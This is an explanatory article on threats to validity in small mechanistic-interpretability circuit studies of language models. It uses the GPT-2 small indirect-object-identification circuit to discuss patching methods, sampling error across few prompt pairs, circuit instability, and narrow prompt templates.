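# Threats to validity in small circuit studies of language models

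## What a small circuit study does and what it claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Much of this research concerns circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with producing a given behaviour. A small circuit study examines one behaviour in one language model on a few prompts, and reports which components and connections produce it. The best-studied example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, picks the right name to end a sentence.

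### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would fit next. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and it processes text through 12 layers in sequence.

At each token position the model carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel from which every component reads and to which every component adds its result. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

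stream after = stream before + attention output + MLP output

The final state is therefore the token's starting representation plus everything the components have added. This additive structure makes circuit studies possible, because a researcher can swap one component's contribution for another and leave the rest of the sum alone.

Two kinds of component write to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer, and the label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

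Each head performs two operations that are easy to confuse. It first assigns attention weights, which sum to one, to the current position and the positions before it, by comparing a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each of these positions. It then computes a "value" at each position, mixes the values in proportion to the weights, and passes the mixture through an output matrix into the stream. The value and output matrices determine what the head adds to the stream, and they are separate from the parameters that determine the weights, so a researcher cannot infer a head's effect from its attention weights alone.

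### One study, step by step

Researchers first choose a behaviour to explain. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

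A study also needs a metric, usually the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". A difference of 3.56 on one prompt means that "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 IOI sentences and scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gives probability to words that are not names, which the logit difference does not measure.

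Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates, sentence frames with slots, which they filled from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of common places and objects. They matched each clean sentence with a corrupted version to form a prompt pair. The corrupted version replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to". It is still grammatical, but no name is the obvious answer. Whatever the two prompts share cancels out in the comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that handle the landmark, while pairing it with the same words in Italian identifies those that register the language.

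Activation patching is the central experiment. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the other prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved value, and records how the output changes. Repeating this for every attention head ranks the heads by how much patching each one changes the output. For GPT-2 small, patching every head takes 146 runs per prompt pair: one clean, one corrupted and 144 patched.

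To compare effects across prompts, many studies rescale the result as normalised recovery:

R = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

In every run, LD is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Suppose, with invented figures, that LD is 3.6 on the clean prompt and −3.4 on the corrupted prompt, in which Mary does the giving. A researcher copies one head's clean activation into the corrupted run, and LD rises to −0.6. Then R = (−0.6 + 3.4) / (3.6 + 3.4) = 2.8 / 7.0 = 0.40. The patch has restored 40% of the gap, although "John" still has the higher logit. R is 0 if the patch had no effect on LD and 1 if it fully restored the clean value, but R has no fixed limits. Barez and colleagues warn that a patched run can overshoot either end and that the denominator can come close to zero, in which case R becomes very large or negative and hard to interpret.

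Wang and colleagues used a finer version of the experiment, path patching, which replaces an activation along a single edge (a connection from one component's output to another's input). They began at the model's output and worked backwards, averaging over more than 200 prompt pairs. Replacing the direct contribution of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with its value from the corrupted prompt sharply lowered the logit difference, while doing the same to 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that shape the queries of the first three, and looked for what those four depend on. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, "to" is the last token of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer.

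| Class | Heads | Where they mostly look | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | from "to" to "Mary" | the name they look at |
| Negative name movers | 2 | from "to" to "Mary" | a push against the name they look at |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | from "to" to the second "John" | a signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | from the second "John" to the first | the position of the earlier "John" |
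| Induction heads | 4 | from the second "John" to the word after the first | the same kind of pointer, by another route |
| Previous token heads | 2 | from the word after the first "John" back to that "John" | a note that "John" came just before |
| Backup name movers | 8 | varied, mostly the names | a name, chiefly when the name movers are missing |

The two sets of name movers show why a head's attention and its output need separate tests. Both sets attend to the right name, so attention maps alone can't distinguish them. To test the output, Wang and colleagues passed representations of names directly through each head's value and output matrices and checked whether the same name appeared among the top five tokens. It did more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, it appeared 98% of the time, but only after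 the researchers reversed the sign of the output. It is not settled why a model would contain heads that work against its own correct answer. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads help the model hedge and so avoid large losses when it is wrong.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but much of the information they write is about the position of the first. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these four heads with their outputs on sentences where the two people had swapped roles, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name about as strongly as it had favoured the right one. Someone looking only at attention patterns would not have predicted the size of this effect, or that it depends more on position than on the name itself.

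Researchers have to choose where in the ranking a circuit ends. Wang and colleagues say their choice of eight backup heads was arbitrary, based on keeping heads outside the other classes whose effect passed a threshold of 2%. They add that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. They also left the MLPs alone, so the 26 heads describe only the attention part of the computation. The MLPs matter too, since removing all of them after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

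The last step tests faithfulness, or how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Ablating a component means removing its contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another prompt. Wang and colleagues used averages over the three-name sentences, taken separately for each template. With all other heads ablated this way, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the original. This score depends on how the ablation is done.

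### Necessity, sufficiency and overlap

A set of components is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when only that set keeps its normal activations. It is necessary if the behaviour fails when the set is removed. Barez and colleagues score sufficiency as performance with everything outside the set ablated, divided by normal performance. They score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance with the set ablated to normal performance. The 26-head circuit thus scores 0.87 for sufficiency.

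Wang and colleagues tested necessity by ablating all three name movers at once. These are the heads with the largest positive direct effect on the answer. To their surprise, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, which is a necessity of 0.05 on the formula above. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had changed their behaviour and taken over the copying. A researcher who had run only the ablation would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

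Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to explain the general problem. In the first, either of two heads can do the job alone. Corrupting one of them in a clean run changes nothing, so a search for necessary components misses both. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, so a search for sufficient components finds both. In the second, the job needs both heads. Corrupting either breaks the behaviour and restoring only one achieves nothing, so the search for necessary components finds both and the search for sufficient components misses them. The direction of patching therefore determines which structures a study can detect. Even a component found to be sufficient may not do the whole task. A late component's clean activation carries the results of all the earlier components that fed into it, so patching it alone can restore the behaviour.

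Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues required completeness as well as faithfulness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should stay close when the same heads are removed from both. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes, produced only small gaps. A search for damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues report this as a failure of their hardest test, and it is good reason to treat the circuit as a strong partial account. Their third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to make a measurable difference in at least some setting. All 26 heads passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

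Minimality in this sense does not establish that no smaller circuit would do. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains that a single example, found by any method, is enough to show that some circuit of a given size suffices, while showing that no smaller circuit suffices requires ruling out every smaller one. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims of minimality that includes held-out data, comparison with null baselines, and stability when the search starts differently or breaks ties differently. A toy write-up of an IOI circuit met most of the criteria but failed on those last two points, so its circuit may have been one of several equally good ones.

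When two searches return different sets of components, researchers need to measure how different they are. Jaccard overlap is the number of items the two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of ten heads with six in common have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43, even though each list shares 60% of its heads with the other. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit as a baseline, without the backup and negative heads and with fewer duplicate token and induction heads. By the counts in the table, it has 13 heads, all of them among the full circuit's 26, so the overlap is 13/26 = 0.5. The two circuits had comparable faithfulness, so researchers could not use that score to choose between them. The completeness tests did separate them, at least when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

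### Three claims of growing reach

The same experiment can support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that replacing the outputs of particular heads changed the logit difference by a measured amount on the prompts tested. A stronger claim is that GPT-2 small uses this circuit to identify indirect objects. The strongest claim is that language models in general identify indirect objects this way.

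Patching gives direct evidence only for the first claim. Heimersheim and Nanda state that its results always apply to a particular distribution of prompts and don't describe behaviour outside it. To support the second claim, a researcher needs prompts that represent the task. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish circuits for a single prompt from circuits for a task, where a dataset represents the task and averaging over it reduces the noise from individual examples. The second claim therefore depends on how well the dataset represents the task. In the IOI templates, the correct name is always the one that occurs once, and outputting the name that occurs once is a narrower skill than finding an indirect object. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, later tested the circuit on sentences that repeat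 both names.

The original study provides very little evidence for the third claim and does not claim to provide more. It includes a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family. A small number of heads also acted directly on the output in that model, but some of them did not attend to the two names, which suggested a more complicated mechanism.

Research methodology has a standard vocabulary for the ways in which such claims fail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out four kinds of validity for trials that test what access to AI does for people, and they carry over to circuits with little change:

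- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether there is an effect, how large it is and how certain. Even the claim about these prompts needs it, because an average over a few pairs may owe its value to one of them.
- Internal validity concerns cause: whether the patched component's role in the task changed the output, or whether the intervention merely disturbed the model. This too bears on the first claim and on everything built on it.
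- Construct validity concerns whether the prompts and the logit difference measure what the study names, here indirect object identification. The claim about the task depends on it.
- External validity concerns where else the finding holds. The claim about the task needs it for other wordings, and the claim about language models needs it for other models.

None of the four makes up for another. Measuring an effect precisely on one template does not show that it holds on others. A thousand sentences from that template are also not a thousand independent observations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which examines psychological research on language models, lists treating outputs from similar prompts as independent among its threats to validity, because doing so inflates the effective sample size.

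Published work often leaves the intended claim unstated. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a sentence such as "this head mediates the behaviour" is a causal claim. The word "circuit" can also refer to different measured quantities and different interventions across papers. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions that its causal conclusions required. The papers commonly reported scores such as faithfulness or ablation effects instead. Ten hand-picked papers are weak evidence about a field. A second audit of 30 papers, with two human coders, found a similar pattern, though some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

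### Why researchers keep studies small

Researchers still use the IOI task in GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because its single-token answer is easy to score, its templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work had already described the heads involved. The task is also attractive because it takes little compute. At 146 runs per pair, ten prompt pairs need 1,460 runs of a model that is tiny by present standards, so researchers can repeat the whole sweep whenever they change the prompts.

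Researchers can also inspect a small set of heads by hand, which nobody could do for thousands. Wang and colleagues plotted attention against output for single heads. They also ran GPT-2 small on repeated strings of random tokens to test whether the supposed induction heads behaved like induction heads outside IOI sentences, and two of them clearly did. These checks help show what a head does in general, which a patching score on IOI prompts cannot establish.

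Researchers also hope, more broadly, that close study of a simple case will produce hypotheses worth testing elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues, writing in 2021 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, developed their framework on toy models that had attention heads and no MLPs, and expected it to be at least partly relevant to much larger models. Wang and colleagues compare their study to biology's use of model organisms, where findings in one species can be valuable beyond it. Their best example is perhaps the backup heads, which first appeared as an oddity in a single task. Wang and colleagues could only conjecture that these heads resulted from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Heimersheim and Nanda treat the same compensation as a general hazard of patching and link it to the "hydra effect" that McGrath and colleagues described in 2023, in which later components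 made up for about 70% of what an ablated one had contributed.

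## How few prompt pairs make measured effects uncertain

When a researcher averages a component's causal effect over a few prompt pairs and presents the average as its effect on the task, the result is uncertain because someone else would have picked other pairs and got a different average. The effect on a single pair has no sampling error. As Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, it has an exact value once the clean and corrupted prompts are fixed.

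### From five pairs to a population

A component's population effect is its average effect over all the prompt pairs that count as instances of the task. Nobody can run them all, so researchers estimate it with the mean over a sample. The standard error describes how far such a mean typically falls from the population effect:

standard error = s / √n

The standard error of the mean effect is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the effect across prompt pairs and n is the number of pairs. A 95% confidence interval extends t standard errors on either side of the mean. In a large sample t is about 1.96, but with five pairs it is 2.78 because five values give only a rough estimate of s.

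Suppose patching one head in five prompt pairs gives normalised recoveries of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 0.40, the standard deviation is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.20/√5 ≈ 0.09. The 95% t-interval runs from 0.15 to 0.65, so patching the head might restore anywhere from about a seventh to nearly two thirds of the gap on average.

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, and here it is 0.5. With five pairs, the interval is ±62% of the mean at this CV and ±124% at a CV of 1. The wider interval includes zero, so the data do not show whether the head helps or hurts. The table gives the interval for other sample sizes. Its last column shows the highest failure rate still possible, at 95% confidence, when a circuit answers every pair correctly.

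| Independent pairs | Interval at CV 0.5 | Interval at CV 1 | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±62% | ±124% | 45% |
| 10 | ±36% | ±72% | 26% |
| 20 | ±23% | ±47% | 14% |
| 50 | ±14% | ±28% | 6% |
| 100 | ±10% | ±20% | 3% |
| 400 | ±5% | ±10% | 0.7% |

Estimating a mean effect to within ±10% with 95% confidence takes about (1.96 × CV / 0.10)² prompt pairs, where CV is the standard deviation of the effect across pairs divided by its mean. That is 96 pairs at a CV of 0.5 and 384 at a CV of 1. With the 200 or more pairs in Wang and colleagues' path patching, the interval is about ±7% at a CV of 0.5 and ±14% at a CV of 1.

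These calculations assume that the researcher drew the pairs independently from the population and that the effects are not badly skewed. Prompts from one template rarely meet the first assumption, and five values are too few to check the second. Mean ablation adds sampling error because it estimates the average from a sample of prompts.

Bootstrapping five prompt pairs gives a confidence interval that is too narrow. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws new datasets from the existing one with replacement, repeats the analysis on each and looks at how much the result varies. With five pairs, the bootstrap standard error of the mean is about 11% too small, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from so few pairs. At a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5, the resulting interval is ±39% of the mean, when it should be ±62%.

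A single prompt pair whose denominator is close to zero can also distort an average of normalised recoveries. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found an example in subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. Unfaithfulness, the distance of a circuit's faithfulness from 1, reached 20 on one prompt but was low on most prompts from the same template. Very high values usually occurred where the full model hardly distinguished the clean prompt from the corrupted one, which made the denominator close to zero.

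Wu and colleagues recommend summing the restored amounts and the gaps over all prompts before dividing one total by the other. In a small sample, the result can differ greatly from the average of each pair's recovery. If four pairs each have a gap of 7 and a restored amount of 2.8, and a fifth has a gap of 0.2 and a restored amount of 0.8, the average of the five recoveries is 1.12. Summing first gives 12/28.2, or 0.43.

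### Picking the largest of 144 heads

The heads at the top of a study's ranking are there partly by luck. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any average effect, so each estimate was only noise. If the estimates were independent and roughly normal, the largest would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above zero. With five pairs and a standard deviation of 0.10 in normalised recovery, the top head would appear to restore about 12% of the gap, even though its expected effect on new pairs would be zero.

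The researcher patches all real heads on the same pairs, so their measured effects are correlated, which makes the expected maximum smaller than it would be for independent heads. The same selection affects heads with genuine effects. The head that ranks first probably does so partly by chance, so its measured effect is probably too large.

Agreement across all five pairs is weaker evidence than it looks. A head that is equally likely to raise or lower the logit difference on any pair has a 1 in 32 chance of raising it on all five. Among 144 such heads, four or five would do so on average.

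Researchers can account for testing 144 heads with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate of 5% by 144. With five pairs, a head's mean effect must then be more than 11 estimated standard errors from zero, so its standard deviation across pairs must be less than a fifth of its mean. With 20 pairs, the requirement falls to about 4.3 standard errors, roughly what a head would reach if its standard deviation equaled its mean. A simpler precaution is to rank the heads on one set of pairs and measure the effects of the top few on another set.

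### How much effects vary in practice

The calculations so far depend on the CV, which Méloux and colleagues measured for edges in GPT-2 small. They computed exact effects on IOI and on the Greater-Than task, in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, a CV of about 0.5. Edges are finer units than heads, so this value is only a guide for studies of heads.

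Exact effects for edges are expensive. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them, and Méloux and colleagues count two runs for each edge and pair, or about 65,000 runs per pair. Most researchers therefore approximate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes the difference in an activation between the clean and corrupted prompts and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to a tiny change in that activation. This would be exact if the response were a straight line. Three variants compute the gradient at more than one point:

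- EAP-IG (inputs) averages the gradient over a series of steps between the clean and the corrupted input. IG stands for integrated gradients.
- EAP-IG (activations) takes the steps between the clean and corrupted values of the internal activations.
- Clean-corrupted averages the gradient at the two ends only.

Effects estimated with basic edge attribution patching (EAP) often had a coefficient of variation (CV) above 1. If the approximation doubles the CV, a researcher needs four times as many pairs for the same precision. EAP also tended to give smaller average effects than the exact calculation, and adding pairs does not correct this error. Researchers who study GPT-2 small's attention heads can calculate the effects exactly instead, which takes 146 runs per pair.

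Méloux and colleagues next tested how this variation affects whole circuits. They used EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They varied the data by bootstrapping 100 resampled datasets, drawing new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrasing the prompts. Circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

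| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard overlap between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Surprisingly, redrawing the same prompts disturbs a circuit more than replacing them. A bootstrap dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out over a third of the originals, and Méloux and colleagues take the low overlap between the resulting circuits as a sign of how much a limited sample matters. The averages for the three conditions cover different tasks, because the study did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. On the five combinations of model and task that all three conditions share, the overlap is 0.43 for bootstrapping and 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two, a wider gap than in the full averages.

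On IOI, circuits from the base Llama model had an error of 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets, which suggests that the conditions differed in some way besides resampling. Méloux and colleagues don't give the size of the datasets they resampled, so readers can't convert an overlap of 0.561 into a number of prompt pairs.

They also report that circuits in the larger models were less stable. Under the bootstrap, the overlap on IOI was 0.67 for GPT-2 small, 0.39 for the base Llama and 0.34 for the instruction-trained one. This comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture, because it covers one small model and two versions of a single larger model from another family. GPT-2 small's perfect overlap of 1.00 on subject-verb agreement is little evidence of stability, because that circuit consisted of a single edge.

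Analysis settings mattered as much as data. Méloux and colleagues varied the estimator, the way of combining scores across prompts and the type of ablation, and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit for the task. For Greater-Than in the instruction-trained Llama, the median circuit had 28 edges. Using the median score instead of the sum, and patching instead of mean ablation, produced a 10-edge circuit with a Jaccard overlap of 0.086, which implies three shared edges. The two circuits had nearly identical errors, at 0.19 and 0.20. On IOI, the clean-corrupted estimator produced a nine-edge circuit that shared one edge with the six-edge median circuit. Subject-verb agreement was less sensitive, with overlaps of 0.53 or more under every setting.

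When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits, but these used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. About half of the 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and a handful appeared in more than 80%. The circuits may well share a stable core of edges and differ in the rest. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since their overlap measure counts important and marginal edges equally.

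They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit meets this threshold. The threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. If two seven-edge circuits each have one edge the other lacks, their overlap is 6/8, or 0.75, which is too low. Two 100-edge circuits could each have 11 edges the other lacks and still reach 0.80.

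The evidence on circuits comes from EAP and its variants, on three tasks with clear-cut answers. Méloux and colleagues expect other methods to be similarly unstable but have not tested this. Those methods also average variable scores over a finite dataset and then apply a cut-off, so a small change in a score near the cut-off can add or remove an edge. Some of the instability may come from noise that better estimators could remove.

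### Better scores and repeated votes

In June 2026, Wu and colleagues published a new scoring method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), to reduce that noise. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the way. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step, then adds up the results.

Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 5, and by 9 in the second, when the gradient is 0. The true effect is 5 × 1 + 0 × 9 = 5, which is also the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 10 by the average gradient of 2.5 and gets 25. Wu and colleagues prove that when a model's output is a sum of separate contributions, conductance always ranks the contributions by the size of their true effects, while integrated gradients can rank them incorrectly.

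To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits in pairs, which gives six overlaps. They did this for two GPT-2 models and two models from Pythia, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI, on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. A method could score perfectly on this test by returning the same edges for every task, so they also checked unfaithfulness. CEAP's was low, but not consistently lower than EAP-IG's.

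Six overlaps among four circuits provide little evidence about variation, though the result held across many models and templates. The result also comes from samples of 1,000. A better estimator brings the scores closer to the exact effects, but those effects still differ from one prompt pair to another, and a sample of five doesn't remove that variation.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, keep only the components whose selection does not depend on particular prompts. Their method deletes each prompt with a fixed probability, runs an existing circuit-finding method on the prompts that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if its selection rate is reliably above a threshold τ. With 99.9% confidence, it then stays in the certified circuit whenever someone adds, removes or swaps up to r prompts, where

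r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(deletion probability), rounded down

With τ at 0.90 and a deletion probability of 0.95, r is 9.

Anani and colleagues applied this to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. The certified circuits were as accurate as the ordinary ones on held-out prompts, with 58% fewer edges on IOI, 38% fewer on a harder version with longer prompts, and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. The certified IOI circuit still had about 4,200 edges, or about 13% of the model's total. Accuracy was 100% throughout, but with only 100 test prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. They also tried nine combinations of settings and reported the best for each task, so the reported results may be partly due to luck.

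The large values of r need care. Each task had 100 prompts for finding circuits, so a deletion probability of 0.95 leaves about five in each run, and 0.99 leaves about one. At 0.99, 37% of runs would have no prompts at all, and the result depends on how the software handles those runs. In experiments on image classifiers, high deletion rates damaged the circuits when there were only 50 images per class, but not when there were 1,000. A study with five prompt pairs can't use the method at these settings, since a deletion probability of 0.95 would empty the dataset in 77% of runs. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the selection, so a stable circuit can still be a wrong account of the model.

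### Failures that a small sample misses

Averages can hide rare failures, and a sample of only a few prompt pairs will probably not include any. If a circuit fails on a share f of prompts, the chance that it succeeds on five out of five is (1 − f)⁵. This chance is 5% when f is 0.45, so five successes rule out only failure rates above 45% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 successes in a row, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299.

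A more general formula, from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, applies when the researcher measures the size of each mismatch between circuit and model. The aim is to put an upper limit on a high percentile, such as the mismatch that 95% of prompts do not exceed. The researcher draws n independent values, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the value at rank k = (p + ε)n, rounded up, where p is the percentile as a fraction and ε is a small margin. The chance that this value is a valid upper limit is

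confidence = probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success rate p is at most k − 1

For the 95th percentile at 95% confidence, a margin of 0.04 requires 59 values. The rank is also 59, so the limit is the largest value seen, and the formula reduces to the count of successes without a failure. A margin of 0.01 gives a tighter limit but requires 1,282 values. The 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005 requires 1,049. With five values, the largest is a 95% upper limit only for the 55th percentile, just above the median.

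uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used these ideas on three published circuits, for IOI, for Greater-Than, and for completing the documentation of Python functions in a small attention-only model. They combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones in every possible way and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart. For IOI the mean was 5.15 and the worst case 14.64. For Python documentation the figures were 3.91 and 12.07, and for Greater-Than 2.09 and 5.31.

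Free mixing made the test harsher than in the original studies, where the corrupted prompt kept the clean prompt's place and object. When the place and object were matched as in those studies, the IOI mean fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above it.

The prompts on which the IOI circuit does worst look ordinary. Given "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full model's first choice was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Six of the ten worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six are the same sentence about Erica and Justin with different corrupted prompts, so the ten cases alone give little support to this explanation. If such failures affect 1% of prompts, a study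 with five pairs has a 95% chance of including none.

### When one pair or a few are enough

A single pair is enough to show that something can happen. If patching a head changes the answer on one prompt, the head can affect the answer. One pair can also refute a general claim. The sentence about Tiffany and Sean shows that the IOI circuit does not always reproduce the model's first choice, although finding that sentence took a large search. If the claim is about how often the effect occurs, the pair has to be fixed in advance or tested again.

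A few pairs are also enough when an effect is large and nearly uniform. At a CV of 0.1, five pairs give an interval of ±12%, and a head's effect would remain significant even after Bonferroni correction for 144 heads. Effects may be uniform in narrow samples, since Wu and colleagues found that circuits for different prompts from the same template were highly similar in most cases. The population effect is then the effect on prompts from that template.

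Researchers can use a first set of five pairs to estimate the coefficient of variation and work out how many more they need. They should plan for more pairs than this estimate suggests, because a standard deviation calculated from five pairs is imprecise. Even if the effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one.

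## What a narrow set of prompt templates leaves out

A dataset can be large without varying in sentence structure. Filling one template with a thousand combinations of names, places and objects shows how much an attention head's effect depends on those words, but not what the head does in sentences with a different structure.

Prompts that share a template tend to give similar effects, so each additional prompt partly repeats what the others have shown. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variance in a head's effect that lies between templates. At ρ = 0 the template makes no difference, and at ρ = 1 every prompt from a template gives the same effect. If a study has n prompt pairs, with m from each template, its effective sample size is

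n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of independent pairs that would estimate the mean equally precisely. If a study has 20 pairs, ten from each of two templates, and ρ is 0.5, then n_eff = 20 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 20 / 5.5, or about 3.6. More pairs from the same two templates would add little precision, because n_eff cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 4 here.

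The table shows 20 pairs divided among different numbers of templates. The last column gives the 95% interval around the mean effect, at a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5.

| Templates | Pairs from each | n_eff at ρ = 0.1 | n_eff at ρ = 0.5 | Interval at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | none |
| 2 | 10 | 10.5 | 3.6 | ±333% |
| 5 | 4 | 15.4 | 8.0 | ±49% |
| 10 | 2 | 18.2 | 13.3 | ±31% |
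| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | ±23% |

The interval for two templates is so wide because the researcher has only two template averages to estimate how much results vary between templates. With one template, the researcher cannot estimate this variation, and so cannot calculate an interval for the task as a whole.

The same calculation applies to larger studies. If Wang and colleagues had spread 200 pairs evenly over their 15 IOI templates, and ρ were 0.5, the pairs would be worth about 28 independent ones. At a CV of 0.5, the interval would be about ±20% instead of ±7%. The real ρ depends on the head and the task, and a researcher needs several templates to estimate it. A researcher who bootstraps should redraw whole templates, because redrawing single prompts treats them as independent. Both the calculation and the bootstrap assume that the templates are a random sample of the ways to pose the task,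 but templates that one person writes by hand are probably more alike than a random sample would be.

### When an average describes none of the prompts

Averaging over templates can misrepresent what each head does, which is a worse problem than low precision. Suppose head A restores 60% of the logit-difference gap in template 1 and nothing in template 2, while head B does the reverse. Each head averages 30% over an equal mix of the two templates. A study that reports only averages would describe both heads as moderately important, which is false for every prompt in the dataset. A third head that restores 35% in both templates would rank first, although it is not the most important head in either.

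The ranking also depends on the mix of templates. With 80% of the prompts from template 1, head A's average effect is 48% and head B's is 12%, so a cut-off at 20% would remove B from the circuit. Measuring faithfulness on the equal mix would not reveal the problem, because a circuit that contains both heads works on both templates. Plotting each head's effect on each prompt would reveal it, because the values for each head would fall into two separate groups.

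Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately produced this situation by mixing the IOI task with sequence completion, in which the model has to continue a repeated list of names. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, kept the top 5% of edges, and scored faithfulness on a scale where 0% matches the fully ablated model and 100% matches the full model.

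| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 63% | 24% |
| Sequence completion only | −47% | 60% |
| Half of each | 63% | 63% |

The sequence-completion circuit did worse on indirect object identification (IOI) than ablating everything, but the mixed circuit did well on both tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 39% were shared with only the IOI circuit, 32% with only the sequence-completion circuit, and 27% with both. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two circuits.

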